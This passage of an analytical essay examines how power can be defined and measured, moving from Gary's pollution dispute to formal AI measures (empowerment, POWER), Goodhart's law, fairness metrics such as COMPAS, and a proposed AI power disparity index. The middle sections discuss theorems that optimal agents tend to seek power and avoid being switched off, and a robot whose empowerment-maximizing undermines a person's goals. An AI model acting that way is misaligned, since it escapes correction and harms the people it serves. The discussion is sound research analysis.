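Asking whether Gary's residents were "worse off overall" is close to asking what was in their interests, so the dispute needs a second round in which we also ban "interests" and its synonyms. People can still disagree about how much risk to their jobs was worth taking for cleaner air, and about what the company owed the city. Banning more words after that does not help. Chalmers allows that a language can run out of other words for stating a dispute, as might happen if "good" were its only moral term and we banned it, but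 he does not think this would make moral disputes merely verbal.

So a real disagreement remains in Gary, but the parties can state it without mentioning power. This supports Macdonald's claim that disputes about power are really disputes about values, and fits Dowding's advice to bring the moral disagreement into the open. People who accept Lukes's definition must settle the moral question before they can apply it, but we can instead use a definition like Oppenheim's, which we can apply without answering that question.

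Chalmers recognizes that the word itself sometimes matters. If a contract or a law contains a disputed word, someone has to decide what it covers. Whether a community counts an act as "torture" may greatly affect attitudes to it, even if a philosopher can separate several senses of the word. "Power" is often like this, as the reply to Oppenheim showed, and subscripts would not help much, because newspapers would drop them. A critical chapter, *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, makes the related objection that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean.

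Chalmers's advice is close to Morriss's question. He thinks we should ask what role we want something to play and then what can play that role, instead of asking what the thing really is. He expects that for most philosophical terms several things will play several roles, and that it will matter little which of them gets the name. He allows for exceptions, where one role is much more important than the others or one thing plays every role best. If power were such an exception, there could be one best measure of it for every use. Ben's case suggests that no single thing plays every role, since a measure that gives the developer the right answer months before the vote gives the inquiry the wrong answer about the snowy night.

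### Purposes are contested too

The main objection to defining power for a purpose is that people also disagree about purposes, so the dispute shifts from definitions to purposes. One researcher may define power to forecast how Gary's council will vote, and another to decide who should be held responsible for the smoke. If only the forecast gets funded and published, whoever funds the research has chosen between the definitions. Lukes argues that how we think of power can help to maintain or undermine existing power relations. A purpose that looks modest and technical may therefore have political effects that its author never considered.

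The people under study may also have purposes of their own. *Redefining Power in Social Psychology* (2025), which brings together research from many countries, criticizes the standard definition of power as unequal control over resources. Power and status are nearly synonymous in some societies and entirely disconnected in others. Marginalized groups often understand power as collective resistance, the preservation of their culture or mutual aid. The article argues that researchers should stop imposing definitions on such groups, though its aim is still to find general principles.

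People who share a stated purpose can still disagree about what it involves. Morriss says that a utilitarian who celebrates people's power to satisfy their wants is not disagreeing with a romantic who regrets their lack of power to develop themselves. This is true when the two are addressing separate questions. But if a town council asked both how to spend a sum of money to empower its residents most, the utilitarian might recommend a shopping centre and the romantic a music school, and their advice would conflict even though they shared the council's purpose.

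One reply is that people can state purposes and compare them. Once someone states a purpose, others can check whether a measure serves it without sharing it, as Gilabert did with Forst. Someone who cares nothing for equality between states can still work out that Luxembourg's vote never affected the Council's decisions. People can also criticize purposes. Anyone who wants to hold US Steel responsible assumes that the company could have acted differently, and evidence might show that it could not. People who disagree about nearly everything else sometimes share a purpose, as when Dahl and his critics both wanted to know whether an elite ruled America.

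If Pennanen is right that the disputes come from using a word to persuade, a researcher can also avoid them by stating that a measure is only for forecasting votes. People may still disagree about what the town most needs to know, and that may be just as hard to settle. But it is an ordinary political disagreement, which towns can deal with in ways such as voting, and voting would be an absurd way to find the correct definition of power.

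### Using several measures at once

Another reply is that we often don't have to choose one measure. The town can publish two figures for each councillor, the bits of choice they have and the number of people who depend on them. Ana has 3 bits and no dependants, and Ben has 1 bit and, say, 400 dependants. Residents who want to know who has the most discretion can read one column, and residents who worry about patients can read the other. Where every measure ranks a pair the same way, people can accept the ranking without agreeing on a measure. If Ana took over Ben's vote, she would lead on both figures. Where the measures rank a pair differently, the pair stays unranked.

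This works until a decision requires ranking one of the unranked pairs. Suppose the town can afford to audit only one councillor and wants to audit the more powerful. Ana leads on one figure and Ben on the other, so the town has to combine the two figures. It might add w bits for every hundred dependants. Ana then scores 3 and Ben scores 1 + 4w, so Ben gets the audit if w is more than 0.5, and Ana gets it if w is less. The number w is a normative parameter, like the weight on clean air in Gary.

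The town has some ways around the problem. If the decision comes up every year, it could audit each councillor in alternate years. If it can afford to, it could also audit anyone who exceeds a limit on either measure, but someone must then set the limits, and a low limit on bits with a high one on dependants has much the same effect as a small w. Often neither option is available. A court deciding whether a firm holds "power" under a statute must say yes or no, and engineers who tell an artificial agent to maximize human power must give it one formula.

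Someone must then choose, and the choice will favour some values over others. The objection that purposes are contested is strongest here, because the town can't set the disagreement aside and has no second figure to use instead. Even so, the residents are choosing w only for this audit. Some choices would also be hard to defend to anyone in the town. If w were 0, for example, the audit would go to the councillor who picks the colour of the benches, however many patients depended on the other councillor.

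## Formal measures for artificial agents, 2005–2022

Much of the debate in AI safety about which single formula to use for an agent's power has concerned two candidates, empowerment and POWER.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a single scoring function that would suit any creature or machine. They wanted to avoid designing a new one for every robot and task, and were not thinking about politics. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status in its group, and a person with more money. They thought all three advantages were alike in giving their owner more options.

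Counting the available actions doesn't capture this, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different days. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory, which engineers use to work out how much a communication line can carry. They treated the agent's actions as the message sent and its later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions could carry to the readings:

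E = max I(A; S).

Here A is the agent's next n actions, and S is its sensor reading after the last of them. I(A; S) is the mutual information between the two, the number of bits by which learning the actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the reading. "Max" means taking the highest value of I(A; S) over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. The score therefore depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does.

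Suppose four actions lead with certainty to four different readings. The agent's empowerment is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

If two of the four actions lead to the same reading, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a lamp switch works nine times out of ten and does the opposite the tenth time, it gives 0.53 bits, and if it works only half the time, it gives none. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show, in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, that in a world without chance empowerment is always the logarithm of the number of distinguishable readings the agent can reach. Ana and Ben therefore get the same scores as on Heitzig and Potham's count of goals, 3 bits and 1 bit.

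Someone still has to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The results are the same if we look only at which page is showing, but different if we include what the hands feel. They decided to count only what the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, it adds nothing to your empowerment. This suits a robot with known sensors, but it leads to an odd conclusion about the council. If Ben never learns whether the hospital stayed open, his vote gives him no empowerment, though the patients depend on it as much as before.

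Which of two positions ranks higher can also depend on the number of steps considered. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a maze that can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring squares. In the middle of a sealed room of nine squares, it can be in five places after one step, which gives 2.3 bits. In a corridor leading to a large hall, it can be in only three, which gives 1.6 bits. After ten steps the room gives at most log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, but an agent that started in the corridor may be able to reach dozens of squares in the hall, so the corridor ranks higher.

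Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows. Suppose one button opens a door and another closes it, but the wires are swapped on half of all days. An agent that can tell when they are swapped has 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent that can't has none. The original formula fixes all n actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) prefers a later version by Capdepuy, in which the agent can adjust its later actions to what it has seen, which can raise the score.

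Salge and colleagues called empowerment "universal" and "task-independent", apart from minor parameters that depend on the agent's niche. Cannell (2022) went further in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, deriving a long list of human drives from empowerment, with sexual attraction as the main exception.

### Markov decision processes and POWER

Some researchers had argued that intelligent machines would seek resources and power whatever their goals, while others had argued that this fear projected human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. They noted that philosophers define power in many ways, and chose to define it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, a version of "power to" rather than "power over".

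Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making choices over time. It consists of a list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state. A reward function, which researchers use to represent a goal, assigns a number to every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t.

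For a state s, the measure is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals R of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect from s onwards if it pursued the goal R perfectly. The measure averages this value over a prior, an assumed probability distribution over the agent's possible goals. A state therefore scores high if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

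The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every future step collects γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying by the factor makes both totals 1.

If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, an agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With k such states the score is k/(k + 1), so if Ana makes one lasting choice among eight options and Ben makes one between two, she has 8/9 and he has 2/3. Choosing among eighty shades of paint would raise her score only to 80/81,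 a much smaller change than the rise from 3 to 6.3 bits.

One state has at least as many options as another if, once we swap the labels on some pairs of states, an agent can do from the first everything it could do from the second. (Tarsney's rule for comparing positions also swaps labels this way.) Turner and colleagues' main theorem about the measure is that the first state then has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate.

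"Most" here is counted over all the versions of a reward function that we can make by shuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose an agent can be shut down for good, or keep running and choose between two rooms, and that the three rewards are 3, 1 and 0. Of the six ways to assign them, four put the 3 in one of the rooms, so running has more POWER, and two give it to shutdown, so shutdown has more. Turner and colleagues compare this count to a vote, and their theorem shows that the state with more options always wins or ties, whichever rewards we start with. The same holds if we start with a prior over goals and shuffle that.

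The vote counts possible goals, but it doesn't give the probability that a real machine has one of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some versions may be much more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues the point much more strongly.

Turner and colleagues also show that the theorem doesn't imply agents will usually go where POWER is highest. In one of their small environments, with goals drawn evenly, one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of goals and is a detour for the rest. They needed separate theorems about behaviour, which require further conditions. One of them implies that agents maximizing their average reward over the long run will tend to avoid any particular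 dead end, such as the "game over" screen in Pac-Man or being switched off. These theorems are about perfect agents that can observe everything in a finite world, and Turner and colleagues caution that they don't prove that hypothetical superintelligent machines will seek power.

Turner and colleagues also had reasons for preferring POWER to empowerment. If an agent is forced to alternate between a place with many exits and a place with few, its empowerment may be high when n, the number of steps ahead, is even and low when n is odd, so it doesn't settle on one value as n grows. The original formula also measures only the agent's control over where it ends up, not over what happens on the way. Turner and colleagues granted that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, and researchers have since used versions that account for whole paths.

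### What the user has to supply

Neither formula gives a number until somebody fills in several inputs.

| Input | For empowerment | For POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the world into states | Which sensor readings count as different | Which states can have different rewards |
| Time horizon | The number of steps, n | The discount rate, γ |
| Prior over goals | None | A probability distribution over reward functions |
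| The agent's abilities | What it knows of its situation, and whether it can react along the way | Perfect pursuit of each goal, unless the user specifies something weaker |

Whether these are facts, conventions or value judgements depends a good deal on whose power we are measuring. The division into states is the most disputed. Several people objected to Turner that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, because a modeller could make dying look like the choice with more options by splitting "game over" into enough separate states. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner answered that the states come from how the agent encodes its world. The claim that the red ghost in Pac-Man corresponds to "5 googolplex states" is therefore a claim about that encoding, and we can check that it is false. If it were true, Turner says, optimal agents really would tend to die at once.

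This is a good answer for a program whose code we can read. For a machine that nobody has built yet, there is still a fact about the encoding, but we have to guess it. Ana has no encoding to look up. We could decide how many shades of green count as different by testing what her eyes can distinguish. Similarly, in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the modeller chooses a sensor that picks out the parts of the future an agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a "resolution convention" among the inputs to empowerment. But to find out how much power the residents have, the natural test is which differences matter to them, and that brings in values.

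The choice of horizon raises a similar problem. If engineers train a system with a discount rate of 0.99, that rate is a fact about the training, but the idea of empowerment doesn't fix its horizon n, which is why Turner and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. The discount rate can reverse a ranking under POWER too. For example, one job might offer an immediate choice of three permanent posts, and another a dull first year followed by a choice of seven. With the even prior, the first scores 3/4 at any discount rate, while the second scores 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.875γ, which is higher only if γ is above 2/3. For an artificial agent we would ask how patient it is, but a town deciding whether its young people have enough power would have to decide how much their later years should count, which is a value judgement.

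The prior over goals can be an estimate, a convention or a value judgement. When we predict the behaviour of machines, it is an estimate of which goals they are likely to have, and evidence could show that it is wrong. The even prior is a convention for when we have no evidence. Shuffling the rewards gives a result without choosing a prior, though it counts every shuffle equally. The prior becomes a value judgement when we use it to say which of people's possible aims matter. Suppose a goal can value a bench colour at anything from 0 to 0.1 and the hospital's being open, or its being closed, at anything from 0 to 1, and we add the two. Ana's POWER is then 0.59 and Ben's is 0.72, the reverse of the earlier ranking. The weights on the hospital and the benches are normative parameters, which the even prior seemed not to need.

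Anyone using such a measure must also decide how capable an agent to assume. Turner and colleagues point out that some course of action would have you pick the winning lottery numbers, so POWER in its basic form counts you as able to win. They offer a version in which the agent follows the best plan it knows of. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five final states, but two of them can be reached only by finding particular actions among an astronomical number. With the even prior, the agent's position scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it has found the three easy states, and 5/6 if it knows everything. An agent's capability is a matter of fact, though it is very hard to measure in people.

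### The hope for a "True Name"

A researcher who publishes a score can state these inputs and let readers object to them. Building a machine that maximizes the score is riskier. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) explained the danger with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel. This is Goodhart's law, that a stand-in for what we want stops being a good one once somebody optimizes for it.

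Wentworth argued that some measures don't fail in this way, although many people conclude that all of them eventually will. In Wentworth's example, engineers want a device whose stray radio signal reveals nothing about its internal signals. Zero correlation between the two isn't enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can always tell whether the signal was 0. If the engineers require zero mutual information instead, an eavesdropper can learn nothing about the internal signals from the radio. Wentworth called such a formula a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation robust enough to work as intended even under strong optimization. Wentworth wanted True Names for goals, optimization and perhaps human values. Power wasn't on the list, but anyone who tells a machine to protect human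 power needs a measure of it that is robust in the same way.

A historian can work with a loose definition of power. The events in Gary had already happened, and nobody had arranged them to score well on it. When the definition gives an absurd answer, the historian notices and sets it aside, as Dahl did with the senator who always followed the majority. A machine that searches millions of possible plans for the highest score has no reason to set such cases aside. If the definition scores some of those plans too high, the search will tend to choose one of them.

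In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) constructed an example in which maximizing a person's empowerment prevents her from achieving her goals. The person has one of four goals. A robot can help her achieve whichever goal she has, or it can block all four and give her a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, she can flip one switch or do nothing at each of three steps, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. If the robot helps, there are only 13 histories (each goal reached at step one, two or three, or none reached), or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore gives her the switches. They suggest this happens because human goals are few and coarse, in the sense that we care whether a room is clean, not where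 each speck of dust lies.

Empowerment looked better in ordinary use. Turner and colleagues cite several experiments in which artificial agents that maximized a human partner's empowerment behaved helpfully. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with no useless options and compared rankings by empowerment with rankings by a score that rises with Heitzig and Potham's metric. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Empowerment is tolerable for rough comparisons, but the switchboard example shows why it is unsafe as an objective. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they study, including the one based on achieving goals, would be a safe objective by itself.

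### Objections to the hope

The first objections came from readers of Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?*. One commenter argued that nobody can ever confirm that mutual information is zero, because two independent fair coins tossed three times each may both come up heads, heads, tails, which looks like a connection. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about formulas that fail in new situations, and that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. If a measure is never more than 5 points from the truth, then whatever scores highest on it is at most 10 points worse than the best available. I think this answers the worry about exactness, but the engineer must still show that the error stays small in untested situations.

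Another commenter separated two ways in which a secure device can fail. An adversary may exploit a leak that the engineers know about, or one they never thought of, such as vibrations. The right formula deals with the first, but helps with the second only by telling engineers what to look for. Similarly, a perfect formula for power would not protect the patients if the model of the town left them out. POWER is built from the terms "agent", "action" and "reward" in a Markov decision process. Another reader pointed out that these are probably not True Names, and that researchers get by with them anyway.

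Wentworth's hope of finding True Names conflicts only partly with the claim that power is essentially contested, because a True Name can be relative to a purpose. Mutual information is the right formula for a device that must reveal nothing to any eavesdropper, but an engineer who only needed to keep the signal from a casual listener could have used a simpler test. Similarly, there might be one True Name for "the ability to achieve whatever goal one turns out to have" and another for "the ability to harm others unpunished". Wentworth's method for finding True Names is harder to reconcile with that claim, because it involves looking at many instances of a concept and abstracting the same formula from any of them. If Haugaard is right that power is a family of overlapping uses, different instances will lead to different formulas.

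In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that empowerment has a useful True Name even when the purpose is clear. He wants machines that help people get what they want without manipulating them. But people's wants are unsettled and easy to influence, and even true information can change them. Byrnes argues that our everyday line between advice and manipulation relies on imagining an uncaused free will, and that a machine able to predict a person in detail would have little use for that idea. He reviews the proposals he could find for drawing the line formally and concludes that none solves his problem.

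The objection matters more for protecting people than for predicting what a machine will do. Someone making predictions can take the machine's goals as given, or draw them from a prior, without asking where they came from, but someone protecting people has to ask how they came to want what they want. If a machine talks the residents of Gary out of wanting clean air but leaves every legal and practical option open to them, their empowerment and their POWER in its basic form do not change, because neither formula includes what they actually want. Lukes thought that shaping people's wants was the most important form of power that his predecessors had missed.

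## Measuring fairness, another contested concept, 2016–2025

While some computer scientists looked for a formula for power, others argued about formulas for fairness. They proved that several natural measures of fairness conflict. Researchers have since proposed applying the method that came out of this debate to power.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS scores were biased. COMPAS is a program that scores American defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that about the same share of Black and white defendants with high-risk scores did reoffend, and argued that the scores were therefore equally reliable for both groups.

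### Why the error rates must differ

Suppose a test predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate, meaning the share who will reoffend, is 50% in one group and 20% in the other. In each group the test flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
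| Of these, how many the test flags | 400 | 160 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, how many the test flags | 100 | 40 |
| False alarm rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The test makes one false alarm for every four reoffenders it flags, so it makes more false alarms in the group with more reoffenders. That group also has fewer people who won't reoffend, so each of them runs a higher risk of a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the connection into one equation:

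false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the test flags. With v and c both at 0.8, the false alarm rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in one group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in the other. If two groups have the same v and c but different base rates, their false alarm rates have to differ.

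Equalizing the false alarm rates creates another disparity. To lower the first group's rate to 5%, the test could flag only 25 of the 500 people who won't reoffend. If 80% of its flags must still be correct, it can then flag only 100 of the 500 reoffenders, so it catches 20% of them instead of 80%. If it still catches 400 of them, then 94% of its flags are correct in that group and 80% in the other, so a flag is stronger evidence of reoffending in the first group.

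In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova's equation implies that a test equally reliable for both groups, and flagging the same share of reoffenders in each, would have a false alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted the scores to be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, whichever group they belong to. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if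 it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

This follows from a little algebra. Let y be the average score of people who will reoffend and x the average score of people who won't. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x. This gives x = 1 − y for the group with a base rate of 50% and x = (1 − y)/4 for the group with 20%. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender must have a score of 100% and everybody else 0.

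Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The results apply to human judges who estimate risks as well as to programs.

Someone could accept these theorems and still hold that fairness has one correct measure, perhaps because only calibration matters. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation about which condition to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and shows that the harm from unequal errors depends on how a court uses the test's results. Suppose judges give 24 months to people the test flags as high-risk and 12 months to everyone else. People in the first group who would never have reoffended then serve an average of 1.8 months longer than their counterparts in the second (15% of the extra 12 months).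 If an agency instead used the scores to decide who gets extra support, as some do, the same gap would mean that people in the first group were more likely to get help they didn't need.

### Saying which fairness is meant

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats the dispute as a problem of measurement. A construct, in social science, is something that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer, such as intelligence or social class. Jacobs and Wallach cite Gallie and call fairness an "essentially contested construct", but they mean only that it has several understandings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. They don't need Gallie's further claim that argument could not settle such conflicts.

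Some researchers hold that nobody can validate a measure until everyone agrees on what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical, since people want to measure many contested things. They ask researchers to state which understanding they are measuring, so that disagreements about what fairness is aren't confused with disagreements about whether a formula captures it. In their view, Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what fairness is. Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing whoever received it, and ProPublica wanted the burden of mistakes to be comparable. Jacobs and Wallach say that this is a debate about values and that putting it in mathematical terms hides the choice from the defendants it affects. Macdonald had made the same observation about power and concluded that power is *not* essentially contested, so whether a concept is called essentially contested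 matters less here than whether researchers state which understanding they are measuring.

Once someone has stated how they understand a concept, others can test a measure against that understanding. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the abstract thing it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of it and illustrate them with measures of social class, teaching and medical need.

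| Aspect | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Income ranks a chief executive above a barista in social class, as we would expect |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | Income misses the wealth of a rich artist who earns little |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | A formula based on pupils' test scores gave a low mark to a teacher whom her principal, colleagues and parents praised |
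| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | A health system used future costs to stand for medical need, and so picked up differences in access to care. Only 18% of the patients it chose for extra help were Black |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that went into no part of it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy |
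| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what we already have reason to believe? | People with low incomes do tend to have worse health, but students from wealthy families are an exception |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers taught to the test |

These tests can expose a fault that matters to both sides of a dispute about values. In COMPAS, a person counts as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years. Police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, and if they watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, they will record more Black reoffenders. The figures of 51% and 39%, which ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on, are therefore rates of rearrest.

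Consequential validity is different, because judging consequences requires values. Jacobs and Wallach say that we shouldn't use a measure where its effects would compromise values we want to uphold. A parent who wants high marks and a parent who wants a broad education could accept the same definition of good teaching and the same figures, yet disagree about whether teaching to the test is a bad effect, and so about whether the measure is valid. Stating the definition at the start therefore doesn't settle every question of values.

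### Measuring other abstract things

Researchers soon had to evaluate chatbots for "reasoning", "harmlessness" and other qualities that are as hard to define as fairness. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a framework from political science that separates a broad concept, with all its meanings, from an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting numbers. One of their examples is text that demeans a social group. A researcher might define it by patterns such as comparing the group to animals, and then ask people to count those patterns in a chatbot's answers. A disabled reader might object that the definition leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". The main advantage of writing the definition down is that she can make this objection without knowing anything about the software. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure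 valid in one context may not be valid in another, so researchers have to check it again for each new use.

Many evaluations don't meet this standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced tests for language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, and the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. These figures are rough, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) offers a standard format for writing definitions and a worksheet for checking them.

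Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, break fairness into three choices that researchers must make to measure it: what harm or benefit is at stake, which differences between people are morally arbitrary (race, for instance), and which are morally decisive and so justify different treatment. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive respects face the same chances of harm and benefit, whatever their arbitrary characteristics. In the COMPAS case, ProPublica in effect treated a high-risk score as the harm, race as arbitrary and actual reoffending as decisive.

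Truong and colleagues applied this scheme to three existing measures of stereotyping in chatbots and found that none of them treated any difference between people as morally decisive. One measure scores the emotional tone of stories about people in different jobs. If a chatbot writes that a janitor is exhausted and an office worker is relaxed, the measure counts the difference against the chatbot, although janitors may have worse hours and pay. Truong and colleagues don't take a position on which differences are morally decisive, and they say their scheme won't resolve disagreements about that.

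### An index of power

Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the study of stereotyping measures, and Seth Lazar, who wrote *Automatic Authorities*, then worked together on power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), they and colleagues including Kim and Kuehnert propose publishing regular measurements of how AI is shifting power between groups. They hope the index will repeat the success of the Human Development Index, which persuaded governments to look at health and education as well as income.

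Kim and colleagues cite Haugaard's account of power as a family of concepts and restrict themselves to power over others, specifically episodic power, meaning its exercise. They adopt a definition from a later textbook that Dahl co-wrote, in which power is a relation "among human actors" where what some people want affects what others do, or are inclined to do, in the direction of those wants. This choice leaves out Arendt's power of people acting together, and probably also investors who put strangers out of work without meaning to. It also leaves out machines, because Kim and colleagues want to track the groups that shape AI systems, not the systems themselves. If an artificial agent escaped everyone's control, this could show up in the index only indirectly, as a loss of power by some human group.

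For each pair of groups, A and B, the index would describe A's power over B in six parts. Four of them come from Dahl's 1957 paper, and the economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 for adding costs.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources A could use | A company's data and money |
| Means | What A does with them | A government passes a law |
| Scope | Which parts of B's behaviour A can affect | A social media company affects its users' political beliefs |
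| Degree | How much A changes the probability of each response | Dahl's M, the difference between two probabilities |
| Cost to A | How expensive it is for A to influence B | A threat costs less than a bribe if B gives in |
| Cost to B | How expensive B's response is | Kim and colleagues describe this once as the cost of complying and once as the cost of refusing, which need not go together |

Kim and colleagues begin with four groups (academia, civil society, the technology sector and government). These groups form 12 relationships, since A's power over B differs from B's power over A, and there are 72 entries in all. Some entries are lists, because the degree needs a separate figure for each thing that A can get B to do. They don't fill in any of the numbers in their proposal.

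Kim and colleagues recommend turning the entries into indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires anonymously and see a summary of everyone's answers after each round. Anonymity matters because the experts have power over one another, and a campaigner may be reluctant to contradict somebody from a large company face to face. The experts would choose the indicators and data sources, and decide how to handle missing data and whether figures for different groups are comparable. The rounds continue until the answers are stable, which can happen without agreement, and if power is contested in Gallie's sense the experts may well still disagree. Much therefore depends on whom the organizers invite, as Kim and colleagues recognize. They suggest recruiting through personal contacts first and then adding people from groups that are missing.

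One indicator they discuss, and admit is imperfect, is the number of press releases an actor issues, as a sign of its means of influencing the political agenda. It would do very badly in Gary, where the campaigners for clean air needed publicity and US Steel kept the issue quiet by saying almost nothing. It would probably rank the campaigners above the company. People can see this failure of construct validity whatever they think about clean air and jobs.

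Their provisional finding that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups also needs better evidence. They infer it from falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. These are changes in the bases of power, which they themselves call inert until somebody uses them. Cheaper hardware and widely available models could also strengthen a university or a campaign group.

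The largest choice Kim and colleagues leave open is how to weight the parts of their index. They call it futile to look for one absolute number for a company's total power over everyone else, and warn that the parts may not be comparable. Yet they also allow for adding the parts up, and the indices they admire are popular largely because each gives a single figure. To rank companies with the index, someone would have to decide how much a law counts relative to a pile of data, and those weights would be normative parameters. The index also wouldn't show which disparities are bad. Kim and colleagues think a government should have more say over regulation than a company, so they don't want all groups to have equal power, and they leave readers to decide when a growing gap calls for action.

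Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, want to identify cases where a small group uses AI to irreversibly disempower most people. This concern leads them to a different definition of power, as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Suppose a company replaces all its workers with machines. Its influence over their behaviour, which the index measures, may shrink because it no longer needs them to do anything. But its power in Stead and Hobbs's sense grows, because it can now get what it wants without them. Stead and Hobbs list this loss of leverage by workers among the ways that concentrated power could become permanent. Neither definition is a mistake, but someone who relied on the index might miss the danger that worries Stead and Hobbs.

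### How far the comparison goes

The comparison holds best for method. With both power and fairness, people can state one reading of the concept, leave others free to reject it, and still find that a particular indicator doesn't capture that reading. The two words also have similar political effects. Jacobs and Wallach worry that officials will adopt a system without further scrutiny once someone labels it "fair", just as readers may stop asking about US Steel once a study reports that it had no power.

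The impossibility theorems have no direct counterpart in the measurement of power. People want a risk score to be calibrated and also to spread its errors evenly, which is mathematically impossible. A town can publish two power figures for each councillor, and they conflict only when somebody wants a single ranking. A machine that has to act is closer to the COMPAS case. In the switchboard example, no action by the robot gives the person both 9 bits of empowerment and the goal she wants, so its designers have to choose between the two.

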